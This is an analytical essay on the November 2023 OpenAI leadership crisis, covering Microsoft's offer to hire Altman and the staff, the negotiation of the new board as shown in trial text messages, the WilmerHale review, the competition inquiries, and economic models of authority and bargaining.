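According to GeekWire, Murati phoned Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman of his dismissal. That was slightly more warning than the one minute Axios reported. "Mira sounded like she had been run over by a truck," Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend. He added that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

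On Saturday morning, while Altman was on a call with the board, Nadella texted him: "Call when done. I have one idea." That evening Nadella forwarded him a message from Smith, who said that Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., short for "responsible artificial intelligence", and would file the papers when the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Smith said Microsoft could then put money into the company and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman replied "kk".

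Smith's message shows only that the paperwork for the subsidiary was ready, although some reports from the trial say that Microsoft had already established it by Saturday. Smith also described the plan as conditional, writing that Microsoft was ready "if that's the direction we need to head".

Nadella announced the new team shortly before midnight on Sunday, San Francisco time, after the board had chosen Shear. Shacknews' *Microsoft hires Sam Altman & Greg Brockman to lead new advanced AI* (2023) reproduces the start of his post. Nadella first reassured customers that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and said he looked forward to getting to know Shear. He then said that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team.

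In the post, Microsoft promised jobs to Altman, Brockman and unnamed colleagues. By Monday morning, according to the employee letter, it had assured OpenAI's staff that the new subsidiary had positions for all of them.

After the letter appeared, Scott publicly promised to match the pay of OpenAI's staff in a post that mentioned their petition. The earliest signatories may therefore have known about the jobs but not the terms. Those who signed later had better information about what leaving would cost them.

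### What the money would have covered

According to Atkins (2026), Nadella acknowledged when he testified in Oakland on 11 May 2026 that he had offered up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. Other accounts, including GeekWire's report of his pretrial deposition, put the cost at about $25 billion, which GeekWire describes as Microsoft's calculation of the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team. The $29 billion figure may be the upper end of the same estimate.

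| | At $25 billion | At $29 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average for each of 770 employees | $32 million | $38 million |
| Share of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation | 29 per cent | 34 per cent |
| Multiple of Microsoft's $13 billion commitment | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Nearly all of the $29 billion must have been for equity. Even if every employee had earned $800,000 a year, the salary reported for some engineers, annual payroll would have been about $616 million, or roughly 2 per cent of the total.

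The accounts differ on which equity Microsoft meant to replace. GeekWire says the money would have matched employees' pay and their unvested equity. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, says the subsidiary would have acquired the stakes of employees who joined it.

The size of the sum suggests that it also included vested units. Under the ownership split reported in 2023, employees and outside investors together held 49 per cent of the business, a stake worth about $42 billion at the planned sale price. Microsoft's lower estimate is about 60 per cent of that. Unvested units alone probably did not make up that much of a stake that employees shared with investors. Microsoft would have had a reason to include vested units, because they would have lost most of their value if everyone left. The calculation is rough because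 OpenAI's profit caps made a unit different from an ordinary share.

The average of $38 million is a poor guide to what a typical employee would have received. According to Gulf News, Brockman's stake was worth $30 billion at the time of the trial, when OpenAI was valued at $852 billion. If he held the same proportion of the company in 2023, his stake was worth about $3 billion that year, around a tenth of Microsoft's total estimate. Recent recruits would have received far less than the average.

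Investors had valued OpenAI at $29 billion in early 2023, and Microsoft was now considering spending about that much on OpenAI's staff alone. The planned share sale would have paid employees and other holders at most $1 billion.

Microsoft would probably not have paid everything at once. Employers who replace a recruit's unvested equity usually give their own shares, which vest over several years. Each employee who stayed at OpenAI or went elsewhere would also have reduced the total.

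### Would Microsoft have gone through with it?

Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team "was definitely not my preferred thing". But he thought the worst outcome would have been OpenAI's people leaving to "go to our competition". At the trial he said he had not wanted Altman and Brockman to start a rival company, or recruiters to hire away the staff. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

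If that was Nadella's real order of preference, his offer was credible even though he hoped never to carry it out. Once OpenAI's staff had started to leave, he would have had no reason to withdraw it, because his choice would have been between hiring them and losing them to competitors.

Nadella had a reason to describe his motives this way in court. Musk was accusing Microsoft of helping to seize OpenAI, and Nadella would look better as the reluctant rescuer of a failing partner than as someone who had raided it. But the messages from that weekend support his account. On Saturday Smith was already treating the subsidiary as one option, and on Tuesday Nadella and his colleagues were helping Altman negotiate his return to OpenAI rather than urging him to start work at Microsoft.

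Altman's behaviour also suggests that he wanted to return to OpenAI. He kept negotiating through Sunday and exchanged texts with Murati about his return until Monday morning. On Tuesday he told the Microsoft executives that he would accept a board without a seat on it. He wrote, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," in the thread that Internal Tech Emails reproduces. He would have had little reason to accept terms he disliked if he had been content with the job at Microsoft.

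In public, Altman treated the move as a real decision. After the settlement, he posted that joining Microsoft had clearly been the best path for him and the team when he chose it on Sunday evening. This is consistent with the texts, because the board had just appointed someone else to run OpenAI that evening, and by Tuesday he had a chance of returning.

The plan would have been difficult to carry out. Other employees may have shared Campbell's reluctance to work at Microsoft, and foreign staff would have needed new visas. OpenAI would still have had a contract for computing power, so Microsoft could not have given all of that capacity to the new team. Microsoft's customers were also using products built on OpenAI's models, and someone would have had to keep the models running while most of the people who understood them changed employers.

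Researchers who move between AI companies normally have to leave their models and code behind. Microsoft's existing licence to much of OpenAI's technology would have removed this obstacle, which might otherwise have been the largest.

Nadella said as much in a 2023 podcast interview with the journalist Kara Swisher: "We are below them, above them and around them." When Musk's lawyer read this back to him as evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, Nadella said that he had been talking about the technology and about what Microsoft would still have if OpenAI imploded. The explanation is plausible, since customers needed that reassurance. But in 2023 he also boasted, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." The claim about people is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's plan to hire people who could do OpenAI's work, which might have cost $25 billion.

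Regulators might also have objected. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can treat the hiring of a company's staff as a merger. It did so after Microsoft recruited most of the employees of Inflection, a much smaller AI company, in March 2024, though it cleared the deal. The Inflection deal shows that Microsoft was willing to take over an AI company's team without buying the company, but hiring OpenAI's staff would have been a far bigger step, and regulators would have scrutinized it much more closely.

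The offer probably gave Altman leverage despite these problems. The directors could not know how many obstacles Microsoft would overcome, and even if the plan had failed for half the staff, OpenAI might still have lost the other half.

### Did Microsoft put pressure on the board?

Nadella testified that he had not demanded Altman's reinstatement. But The Indian Express quotes McCauley's testimony that, as far as she could recall, he "wanted to restore things to as they had been". She added that the directors had not thought this was right.

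Both may be accurate, because a person can make a wish plain without demanding it. The post on Sunday night supports Nadella to some extent, because in it he publicly welcomed the chief executive the board had just chosen to replace Altman. The messages GeekWire quotes contain no threat to cut off OpenAI's computing power, which was the most damaging thing Microsoft could have done.

Nadella complained that the directors had never explained their decision. He told the court that the phrase "consistently candid" was not enough for a company that had invested in OpenAI and depended on it, and that the board should have described the incidents behind the phrase. The directors gave him no clear answer when he spoke with them, and he supposed that jealousy or poor communication might be involved. "It was sort of amateur city, as far as I'm concerned," he said. According to The American Bazaar,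 Microsoft had first wanted to know whether the board had discovered something like fraud or a security problem.

This was a fair complaint about the board's conduct, but Microsoft had its own explanation before the new team became public. On Sunday morning Scott wrote to Nadella and others that Sutskever "had been increasingly at odds with his boss, Sam, over a variety of issues" (Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026). Scott described a personal conflict, whereas the directors were concerned about whether they could believe their chief executive. Executives who saw the dispute as a quarrel between colleagues had little reason to help the board hold out.

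Musk's lawyers tried to portray Nadella as "an unseen influence" behind Altman, in the words of a New York Times report quoted by Internal Tech Emails. The lawsuit alleged that Microsoft had helped to engineer a coup against the board. Outside the courtroom, one of the lawyers, Marc Toberoff, pointed to Nadella's part in vetting new directors and said that a man with a duty to maximise Microsoft's profits had been choosing the people who controlled a charity.

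Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus" for the directors as they considered how best to serve the nonprofit's mission. She said it made the employees' threat more credible and gave Altman "significantly more leverage to demand his own reinstatement". Toner had some reason to stress outside pressure, because she had lost her seat in the settlement. But her testimony fits the order of events, and it does not depend on Nadella having secretly demanded anything.

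Microsoft's open promise to hire any employee who left OpenAI, and match their pay, weakened the board's position whatever Microsoft intended, and without Microsoft having to tell the board what to decide. Nadella testified that he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees", by which he may have meant keeping them from scattering. But he almost certainly saw that the promise also made it easier for employees to defy the board.

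His denial therefore covers only whether he ordered or organised Altman's return, and the evidence is too thin to show that he did. There is good evidence that he wanted Altman to return and that his offer strengthened the people who were demanding it.

In Musk's lawsuit, Microsoft faced a single claim, that it had aided and abetted a breach of charitable trust. Microsoft argued that it had known of no conditions on Musk's donations and had become involved only after he left, its trial lawyer told The American Lawyer (2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never considered what Microsoft did in November 2023.

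### The observer seat

*The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) appeared the morning after the settlement. The outcome suited Microsoft because OpenAI's staff stayed together, and Microsoft kept its licence and its prospects of a return on its investment without having to pay for 770 new employees.

Nadella still wanted changes. On Monday he had said that "surprises are bad" and indicated that Microsoft expected a larger role in OpenAI's governance. He left it unclear whether this meant a seat on the board (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

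On 29 November OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on its board. Board observers can attend meetings and usually see the directors' papers, so the arrangement gave Microsoft information but no share of the nonprofit parent's formal authority.

A board observer might not have prevented the surprise Nadella complained about. The four directors appear to have dismissed Altman in writing, without a meeting of the full board, so an observer who attended every meeting could have missed the decision.

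Microsoft gave up the observer seat in July 2024, after less than eight months. It said the new board had made significant progress and the role was no longer necessary. Competition authorities were examining the partnership by then, so Microsoft also had a reason to look less involved. Microsoft lost little by giving up the seat, since its licence and its veto over major transactions came from contracts.

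### The competition inquiries

The Competition and Markets Authority announced in December 2023 that it was looking at whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger. Under British law, the lowest degree of control over a company is "material influence", and the next is de facto control, the ability to determine the company's policy in practice. Moving from one to the other can count as a new merger even if nobody buys a share. The authority asked, among other things, whether Microsoft's role in Altman's return had moved it from material influence to de facto control.

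In March 2025 the authority found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained de facto control, so there was no new merger to investigate. It said this decision did not mean that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

The finding counts against Matt Levine's claim during the crisis that Microsoft's money had in effect bought control. But it is limited evidence about that weekend, because the authority was applying a legal test to the whole relationship, including how it had developed since. A company can decisively influence one decision in an emergency without being able to dictate policy from month to month.

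In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI and three other companies to hand over information about AI partnerships. A year later its staff published a report warning that such deals could restrict other developers' access to computing power and skilled engineers, and could make it costly for an AI company to change suppliers. The report was an industry study and did not find that Microsoft had broken the law. In November 2024 news organisations reported that the commission had begun a broader antitrust investigation of Microsoft that covered its AI business.

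OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wrote in early 2026 that the company used several suppliers of computing power, up from one three years earlier. Under an agreement announced as the trial began, OpenAI can offer its products on any company's cloud. Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

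## Altman's allies and the negotiated return

Microsoft could offer Altman a job, but only the directors who had dismissed him could reinstate him at OpenAI. Only they could elect their successors, so they had to do it before resigning. The two sides therefore spent much of their time from Saturday 18 to Tuesday 21 November arguing over who would join a new board, and many people helped Altman make his case.

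### What each ally supplied

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described that help in detail in a New Yorker investigation published in early April 2026. They said they had spoken to more than 100 people familiar with Altman, according to AI Directory. They wrote that after his dismissal, Altman returned to his San Francisco house and planned his reinstatement with Chesky, the communications consultant Chris Lehane, some former staff and a team of lawyers.

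Lehane and Chesky helped with the press. Lehane encouraged Altman to be active on social media, and Chesky passed on negative information about the board. Altman's side was eager to talk to reporters, while the directors published almost nothing and would not give a single example of what Altman had done wrong.

By some accounts, Altman also told Murati that his team was looking for damaging information about her and the people responsible for his removal. He later said he did not remember saying this. If he said it, fear for her reputation could have been another reason Murati, then interim chief executive, kept her distance from the board. The available texts between them show only that she was helping him.

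The New Yorker's investigation covered much more than that weekend. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine as describing memos by Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Altman called the New Yorker article "incendiary" in a blog post that also discussed an attack on his home, according to AI Productivity's *Sam Altman Responds to New Yorker Profile Questioning His Trustworthiness*.

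AI Directory reports that Altman, in his reply, also admitted that he had avoided conflict in his dispute with the 2023 board. This is a milder explanation for some of the behaviour his colleagues described under oath. A chief executive who dislikes confrontation may tell two people opposite things because each wants to hear something different. This would mislead a director trying to find out what is happening in the company, much as deliberate deception would.

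Brockman had lost his board seat along with Altman and resigned within hours, so he negotiated beside Altman from outside the company. Jason Kwon and Brad Lightcap stayed in their jobs and, with Murati, pressed the directors for a new board. They could hurt the directors by withholding their support, because any replacement for Altman would depend on them to keep the company running.

The investors' help was mostly financial. Thrive Capital could call off its share purchase. The Information reported that two other venture investors, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global, were also trying to get Altman reinstated. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested early in OpenAI, said publicly that he wanted Altman back but would support whatever he did next. His support gave Altman the prospect of funding for his own company, an alternative to returning to OpenAI that did not depend on Microsoft.

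Fortune (2023) reported that some investors were also keeping legal action "on the table" if Altman did not return. Their legal case was weak, but making the threat conditional gave them leverage, because the directors could end it by reinstating him.

Investors also prepared a list of people who could replace the directors. Bloomberg reported that it included Bret Taylor. The list was useful because the directors could not hand over the charity until suitable people had agreed to run it.

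### The first talks and their collapse

On Saturday, The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and bring Altman back, but had let a deadline to do so pass. According to The New Yorker, Altman insisted several times that every director who had supported his removal should go. Bloomberg reported that he also would not return unless the board absolved him of wrongdoing.

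To agree to both demands, the directors would have had to declare that they had dismissed an innocent man, then hand the charity to people acceptable to Altman. They had dismissed him because they did not trust what he told them, and nothing since Friday had restored that trust. They could resign without changing their minds about him, but they could hardly sign a statement clearing him.

The candidates for the new board were another difficulty. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chesky and the businesswoman Laurene Powell Jobs were under consideration. As a director, Chesky would have supervised Altman after helping him fight the board. Microsoft reportedly wanted a seat too.

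On Sunday, Altman and Brockman negotiated at OpenAI's headquarters, with Nadella as mediator, according to Bloomberg. Nadella was hardly neutral, since Microsoft had its new subsidiary ready for Altman, but he could talk to both sides, and D'Angelo was willing to deal with him.

D'Angelo seems to have been looking for a compromise that evening. AIChief's *Mira Murati's Deposition* quotes a text in which Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration". Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it "doesn't work" and that they needed to start preparing "plan b", presumably the move to Microsoft. AIChief appears to be rewriting The Verge's report and does not name the proposed members, so we cannot judge how reasonable the offer was.

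Even so, the text indicates that at least one director was still trying to put together a deal and that Altman and Nadella turned down a version of it. This complicates the usual story that the board broke off the talks by appointing Shear. Both sides were also preparing for the talks to fail. Before settling on Shear, the directors had reportedly approached Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, and Alex Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, but both declined.

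By then, Altman and Murati's texts included the assessment "directionally very bad", as quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. The directors named Shear late that night, and Microsoft announced its new team soon afterwards.

### Shear as go-between

Shear, the chief executive chosen by the board, at first acted as though he meant to keep the job. He promised an investigation into the dismissal and denied that a disagreement over safety had caused it. He also said the board supported selling OpenAI's technology. This was useful reassurance for customers, but it made the dismissal harder to understand, and Shear could not tell employees what the board had objected to.

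Shear soon needed an answer too, and threatened to resign if the directors would not give him evidence. Nearly all of his new staff had signed the employee letter and were threatening to go to Microsoft, which would have left him with few people to lead. According to a headline in Fortune, Shear had once likened working for Microsoft to selling his soul.

Both sides could nevertheless talk to Shear. The directors had chosen him, so they could not dismiss him as one of Altman's friends, and he had no history with OpenAI to defend. Altman told Nadella and Scott on Tuesday afternoon that Shear thought the talks were "looking reasonably positive" and was about to get on a call with the directors.

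Microsoft's executives wanted Shear on the new board. "They already picked him and he seems sane," Scott wrote, in the thread that Internal Tech Emails reproduces. Nadella said he had told D'Angelo that the directors needed Shear "for their own reputation." He apparently thought that keeping the directors' own appointee would make their reversal look less like a complete defeat. Altman replied that his side had already offered this and was still happy to do it.

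Shear did not get a seat in the end, and the messages do not show why. He had spent most of his two days as chief executive negotiating Altman's return. In a message to staff on 29 November, which OpenAI published, Altman credited him with a "key and constructive role" in the outcome.

### The messages of 21 November

The same thread shows how the final board took shape on Tuesday. It began at 10:53 a.m. between Altman, Nadella and Scott. Nadella added Smith in the afternoon, and then added Taylor so that he could see the names too.

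At 4:49 p.m. the plan was for a five-member board. Nadella asked Altman whether this still meant Lawrence Summers, Belinda Johnson and "you three". He did not name the three, but they apparently included Altman. Altman answered that Summers was settled and the other seat was open. Johnson had been chief operating officer of Airbnb, Chesky's company, but the thread does not show who suggested her.

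Altman then asked whether Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, would be acceptable. Nadella answered "No," and Scott replied "Strong strong no." GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports on the version of the thread with the candidates' names restored.

The Microsoft executives then offered a dozen new names of their own:

| Proposed by | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Nadella | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Ursula Burns, former head of Xerox |
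| Smith | Anne Sweeney, formerly of Disney; Leslie Kilgore, formerly of Netflix |
| Scott | Amy Rao of Human Rights Watch; Emilie Choi of Coinbase; Amy Chang; Julia Hartz, co-founder of Eventbrite; Ciporra Herman, formerly of Facebook; Maynard Webb, formerly of LiveOps; Jeff Weiner, former head of LinkedIn; Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director |

Scott also jokingly suggested himself, and Nadella gave the message a thumbs down. Nadella objected to Gordon as well, because of his connection with Amazon. Scott pointed out that Gordon had left Amazon's board but conceded the point.

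Nadella testified in May 2026 that he had opposed Greene and Gordon because they had ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI, GeekWire reported. A partner that shares confidential plans with OpenAI could reasonably worry about a director who is close to a rival. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power, and a director who knew Google's or Amazon's cloud business might have helped OpenAI negotiate with Microsoft. Microsoft's executives had no similar objection to people connected with Microsoft. Weiner had run LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and Kilgore had sat on LinkedIn's board.

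None of the twelve was known mainly for work on AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella about this, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem. He said OpenAI needed a board with "the right sort of maturity" to make sure the company "doesn't blow up".

At 7:15 p.m. Altman was "still waiting for a proposal", and Taylor was on a call with the directors. At 7:54 Altman asked the Microsoft executives "would you do this" about an offer that would make Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo the board, with Altman as chief executive and Taylor in charge of an investigation. The timing suggests that the offer came out of Taylor's call with the directors and that Altman was asking for advice on it, although GeekWire describes it as Altman's proposal.

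The plan no longer gave Altman a board seat, as it had that afternoon. Smith noticed at once and warned that Summers would decide Altman's future. He called Summers smart "but so mercurial" and the plan "too risky".

Smith was working out how the three would vote. D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman four days earlier, while Taylor had been on the investors' list. If those two disagreed about Altman, Summers would have the deciding vote. Altman said he would accept this because of his conversations with Summers. He did not like the arrangement but wanted to save OpenAI, and he asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella replied by asking for Summers' phone number so that he could call him that night.

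At 10:38 p.m., about half an hour after the public announcement, Altman thanked the group for its "partnership and trust". GeekWire gives the time as 2:38 p.m., which looks like a time zone conversion error because it is exactly eight hours earlier and falls before the announcement.

### Did Microsoft have a veto?

Two accounts of Microsoft's part in these messages are each partly right. GeekWire calls it "something closer to a shadow veto". Nadella told the court that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussion by asking for his views, and that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

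The directors could formally have elected Greene that evening without asking anyone. But Altman was asking for permission when he asked whether she would "be ok with you". The thread does not mention her again after the two refusals. Because Altman was one of the two parties to the negotiation, a name he stopped proposing was much less likely to reach the board.

Microsoft's influence also had limits. Smith thought Summers was too risky, but Summers joined the board anyway. Nadella wanted Shear on the board but didn't get him. None of the twelve people the executives suggested joined that week. Microsoft did not choose the board, though the messages show that Altman cared a great deal about keeping the company happy and that it could probably block a candidate it didn't want.

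Taylor's presence in the thread is harder to assess. Nadella had added him to a private conversation about possible directors with Altman and Microsoft's executives when Taylor was about to chair the board and oversee the investigation of Altman. Taylor also spoke to the directors that evening, as any mediator would have had to, and they trusted him enough to elect him. But none of the four directors who had dismissed Altman was in the thread, so they could not see what Altman and his supporters were telling Taylor.

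### What each side obtained

Tuesday night's settlement was an agreement in principle. Fortune (2023) reported Altman's official reinstatement eight days later, on 29 November, the day OpenAI published his and Taylor's messages to staff.

| | Wanted | Obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | His job, the departure of everyone who had voted against him, and a declaration clearing him | His job and the departure of three of the four; an investigation instead of a declaration; no board seat |
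| Brockman | To return with Altman | His job as president, but no board seat |
| Independent directors | A company run by someone they could trust | D'Angelo's seat, a board with no OpenAI employees on it, and an investigation |
| Staff | Altman and Brockman back, every director gone, and Taylor and Will Hurd on the board | Altman, Brockman and Taylor; D'Angelo stayed and Hurd did not join |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's staff kept together, and more influence over how it was governed | The staff, and a non-voting observer on the board |
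| Investors | Altman back | Altman back, but no seats |

Altman made real concessions. On Saturday he had wanted the board to clear him, but on Tuesday he agreed to let lawyers investigate him. He would also work for the next few months under a board on which he had no vote. If the 2016 rule on written decisions still applied, the three directors could have dismissed him in writing without his knowledge.

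The directors gave up more. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever lost any say over OpenAI, and Altman, whom they had judged unfit to run it, was running it again. D'Angelo kept his seat, so the new board had one member who knew why they had acted, having read Sutskever's memo and taken part in the discussions. But the other two members were newcomers, and he could not act against Altman without persuading one of them.

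Fortune (2023) described Toner and McCauley as "coup plotters" who were now out, but Altman thanked them for the "huge amount of effort" they had put into reaching a solution. He also said he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever, whose future at the company was still under discussion. Pachocki, Sidor and Mądry, the researchers who had resigned on the first day, came back. Murati returned to her post as chief technology officer. According to Altman, OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer.

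In the same message, Altman thanked Hurd, Chesky, Taylor and Summers for putting their lives on hold to help. Taylor and Summers would now oversee the investigation into his conduct.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed the special committee in charge of the investigation. They interviewed several law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin. The committee hired the firm on 8 December 2023, and OpenAI announced the results three months later.

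The lawyers were to examine the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. They did far more work than the four directors had done before acting, reviewing more than 30,000 documents and conducting dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the former board's advisers. They looked into the complaints that had reached the directors in 2023 and some other issues they identified themselves.

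Several of WilmerHale's findings favour the directors and are hard to reconcile with the story of an "evil coup". The firm concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion" and that the public announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted" their decision and their reasons for it. Taylor told reporters that the review also found the board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

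The review also found that the directors had acted on an "abridged timeframe", given key people no warning, made no full inquiry, and not let Altman respond to their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. Sutskever later testified that the process was rushed and that the staff's reaction surprised him, which is consistent with these findings.

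WilmerHale also found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors and customers. This finding fits Toner's explanation, but it could mislead readers who don't know that some of the statements that led the directors to distrust Altman were about safety reviews.

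The published summary contains no finding on whether Altman had lied to the directors. The phrase "breakdown in trust" would fit either a dishonest chief executive or a board that was wrong about an honest one. Confirmation that the announcement gave the directors' real reasons does not settle the question either, because the directors could have been sincere but mistaken.

After hearing the findings, the special committee and the board expressed "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman. The summary does not attribute that statement to WilmerHale, which concluded only that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The committee then recommended that the board endorse rehiring both men. By March 2024 they had been back at work for more than three months, and a different recommendation could have restarted the crisis. Taylor and Summers therefore had strong reasons to hope for findings that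 would let them avoid that, however fairly the lawyers worked.

### The missing report

Many employees and executives had expected to read a full report, according to The New Yorker, but WilmerHale released none. OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs. It describes no incidents, quotes no documents and does not report what any witness said.

It is unclear whether a full written report exists. OODA Loop wrote in March 2024 that the lawyers had submitted "their report", but that could mean a spoken presentation. OpenAI said in its announcement only that WilmerHale "briefed" the special committee several times. Clients sometimes prefer to hear sensitive findings aloud because an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to demand a document. OpenAI had good reason to expect lawsuits, but nobody has shown that it chose spoken briefings for this reason.

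Altman later recalled that the directors who joined after the crisis had received oral briefings on the investigation, but someone involved disputed this to The New Yorker. Three new directors joined on the day OpenAI announced the results, and they would be responsible for supervising Altman. If nobody had briefed them fully, they knew little more about the case against him than anyone who had read the public summary.

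OpenAI or WilmerHale could settle much of this by publishing the full findings, with junior employees' names removed if necessary. Until then, the review is good evidence that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman and handled the dismissal badly. The sworn testimony from *Musk v. Altman* is more useful for judging whether they were right about him, since readers can at least see who made each accusation and how that person answered a hostile lawyer.

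### Altman's return to the board

Altman regained his board seat less than four months after losing it, on the day OpenAI announced the results of the review. The three new directors were Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann in the text messages, though no public evidence shows whether this led to her election.

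OpenAI also announced a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and new board committees, including one on its mission and strategy. The hotline might have helped in 2023, when executives had to take complaints about Altman to individual directors in secret.

The board now had seven members, and Altman had only one vote. His seat still gave him some protection against another surprise dismissal. Under the 2016 rules, his opponents would again have to remove him as a director before they could dismiss him in writing. Of the four directors who had ousted him in November 2023, only D'Angelo remained.

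Summers, whose temperament had worried Smith, stayed on the board until November 2025, when he resigned after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. His resignation was unrelated to Altman. D'Angelo was still on the OpenAI Foundation's board in May 2026, when GeekWire listed its eight members. Taylor chaired the board, and Altman was also a member.

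## Which source of leverage was decisive

The employees' ability to leave together did more than anything else to reverse Altman's dismissal, and Microsoft's job offer did the most to convince the directors that the employees might leave. The pending share sale and the investors' pressure mattered less. This ranking depends on judgements about what would have happened otherwise, some much firmer than others.

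### Information and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority over a decision from effective control over it, which it calls real authority. In one example, a company's managers have real authority over decisions that formally belong to its board of directors. The board can overrule the managers, but if they know far more than it does, it will usually approve what they propose, because choosing without their knowledge could lead to a worse result.

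In the model, a superior learns enough to choose a project herself with probability E, and her subordinate learns enough with probability e. She chooses if she is informed and accepts his proposal if only he is, so he decides with probability (1 − E) × e. If a board has a 20 per cent chance of being informed and its chief executive a 90 per cent chance, the chief executive decides 72 per cent of the time. If the board's chance rises to 80 per cent, his share falls to 18 per cent.

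Before the dismissal, OpenAI's independent directors did not work at the company and depended on Altman for information. Sutskever's memo gave them another source, and they soon dismissed Altman, which they had always had the authority to do.

In the model, a subordinate can also have a motive to keep his superior uninformed. He gains from informing her only if the fraction of his preferred outcome that he can expect from her choice is greater than e. If e is 90 per cent, he must expect more than nine-tenths of what he wants. Even a chief executive who mostly agrees with his directors may therefore prefer to tell them little, though this does not show that Altman acted on such a motive.

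Aghion and Tirole's basic model cannot explain Altman's return, because in it an informed superior who overrules her subordinate always succeeds. The model leaves out the subordinate's option to quit, since it assumes that her choice never leaves him worse off than doing nothing would. Aghion and Tirole note that quitting would matter if her choice could hurt him badly, as it did at OpenAI. The better-informed side also did not win at OpenAI. By Monday the directors knew the case against Altman and most of the employees who signed the letter did not, yet the employees got most of what they wanted.

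A variant called contingent delegation fits the crisis better. The superior lets her subordinate act and can reverse his decision afterwards, but only at some loss to herself. If she would lose 50 by reversing it, she will do so to gain 80 but not to gain 20. The directors may have been right about the harm Altman was doing and still have badly underestimated the harm that removing him would cause.

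### Control of assets when the main asset is people

In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) treat ownership as the right to keep other people from using an asset, and they use a story about a yacht to show how this right gives an owner influence over people.

A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one customer, a tycoon, and nothing to anyone else. He needs a yacht to serve it. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon to agree before he can sell his cooking. The three split the 240 equally, and the chef's 80 does not cover the 100 he would spend. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef can replace the skipper and split the 240 between themselves. The chef then gets 120, so he learns the cuisine. He serves the tycoon's interests because the tycoon controls the yacht.

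The nonprofit parent had this kind of control because it could shut anyone, including Altman, out of OpenAI's offices and systems. Hart and Moore also separate control of an asset from a claim on its profits, so by their definition a charity could own the business even with a small financial stake in it.

OpenAI's researchers could continue their work at Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Microsoft had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology and ran the computers the researchers used, so they would have had most of the same resources there.

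Hart and Moore argue that a crucial difference between owning a firm and buying from it is that an owner can dismiss individual workers, while a customer who dislikes one worker can only stop dealing with the whole firm. The directors tried to dismiss Altman and keep everyone else. When the employees threatened to follow him, the directors faced a choice much like the customer's, between keeping Altman and losing the staff along with him.

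The theory fits less well when the most valuable asset is what people know. Moore (1991), in *The Firm as a Collection of Assets*, argues that nobody can buy or sell people's skills and knowledge, so one person influences another by controlling physical capital. OpenAI owned many non-human assets, but its future models depended on researchers who could resign.

Hart and Moore also assume that everyone bargains with the same information and reaches an efficient deal over money. At OpenAI, nobody knew how many employees would leave, and the independent directors were not seeking money, so a bigger share of the profits would not have made them trust Altman.

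Employees usually have another reason to stay. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's business school, two of its finance professors, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, consider relationships with colleagues the investment most specific to a particular firm. Someone who resigns alone leaves those relationships behind. Microsoft offered to hire everybody, so OpenAI's staff could expect to keep them.

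### A bargaining example with invented numbers

Suppose the directors value OpenAI at 100 with a new chief executive and all its staff, and at 60 with Altman back. Suppose also that if they refuse to reinstate him, the value of 100 falls in proportion to the share of staff who leave. They should then hold out only if more than 60 per cent of the staff would stay, which is more than 462 people at a company of 770.

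These values are invented, but they help show how much the directors would have had to discount the employee letter. Even if all of the about 25 people who did not sign it had stayed, more than 437 of the 745 signatories, or 59 per cent, would also have had to stay.

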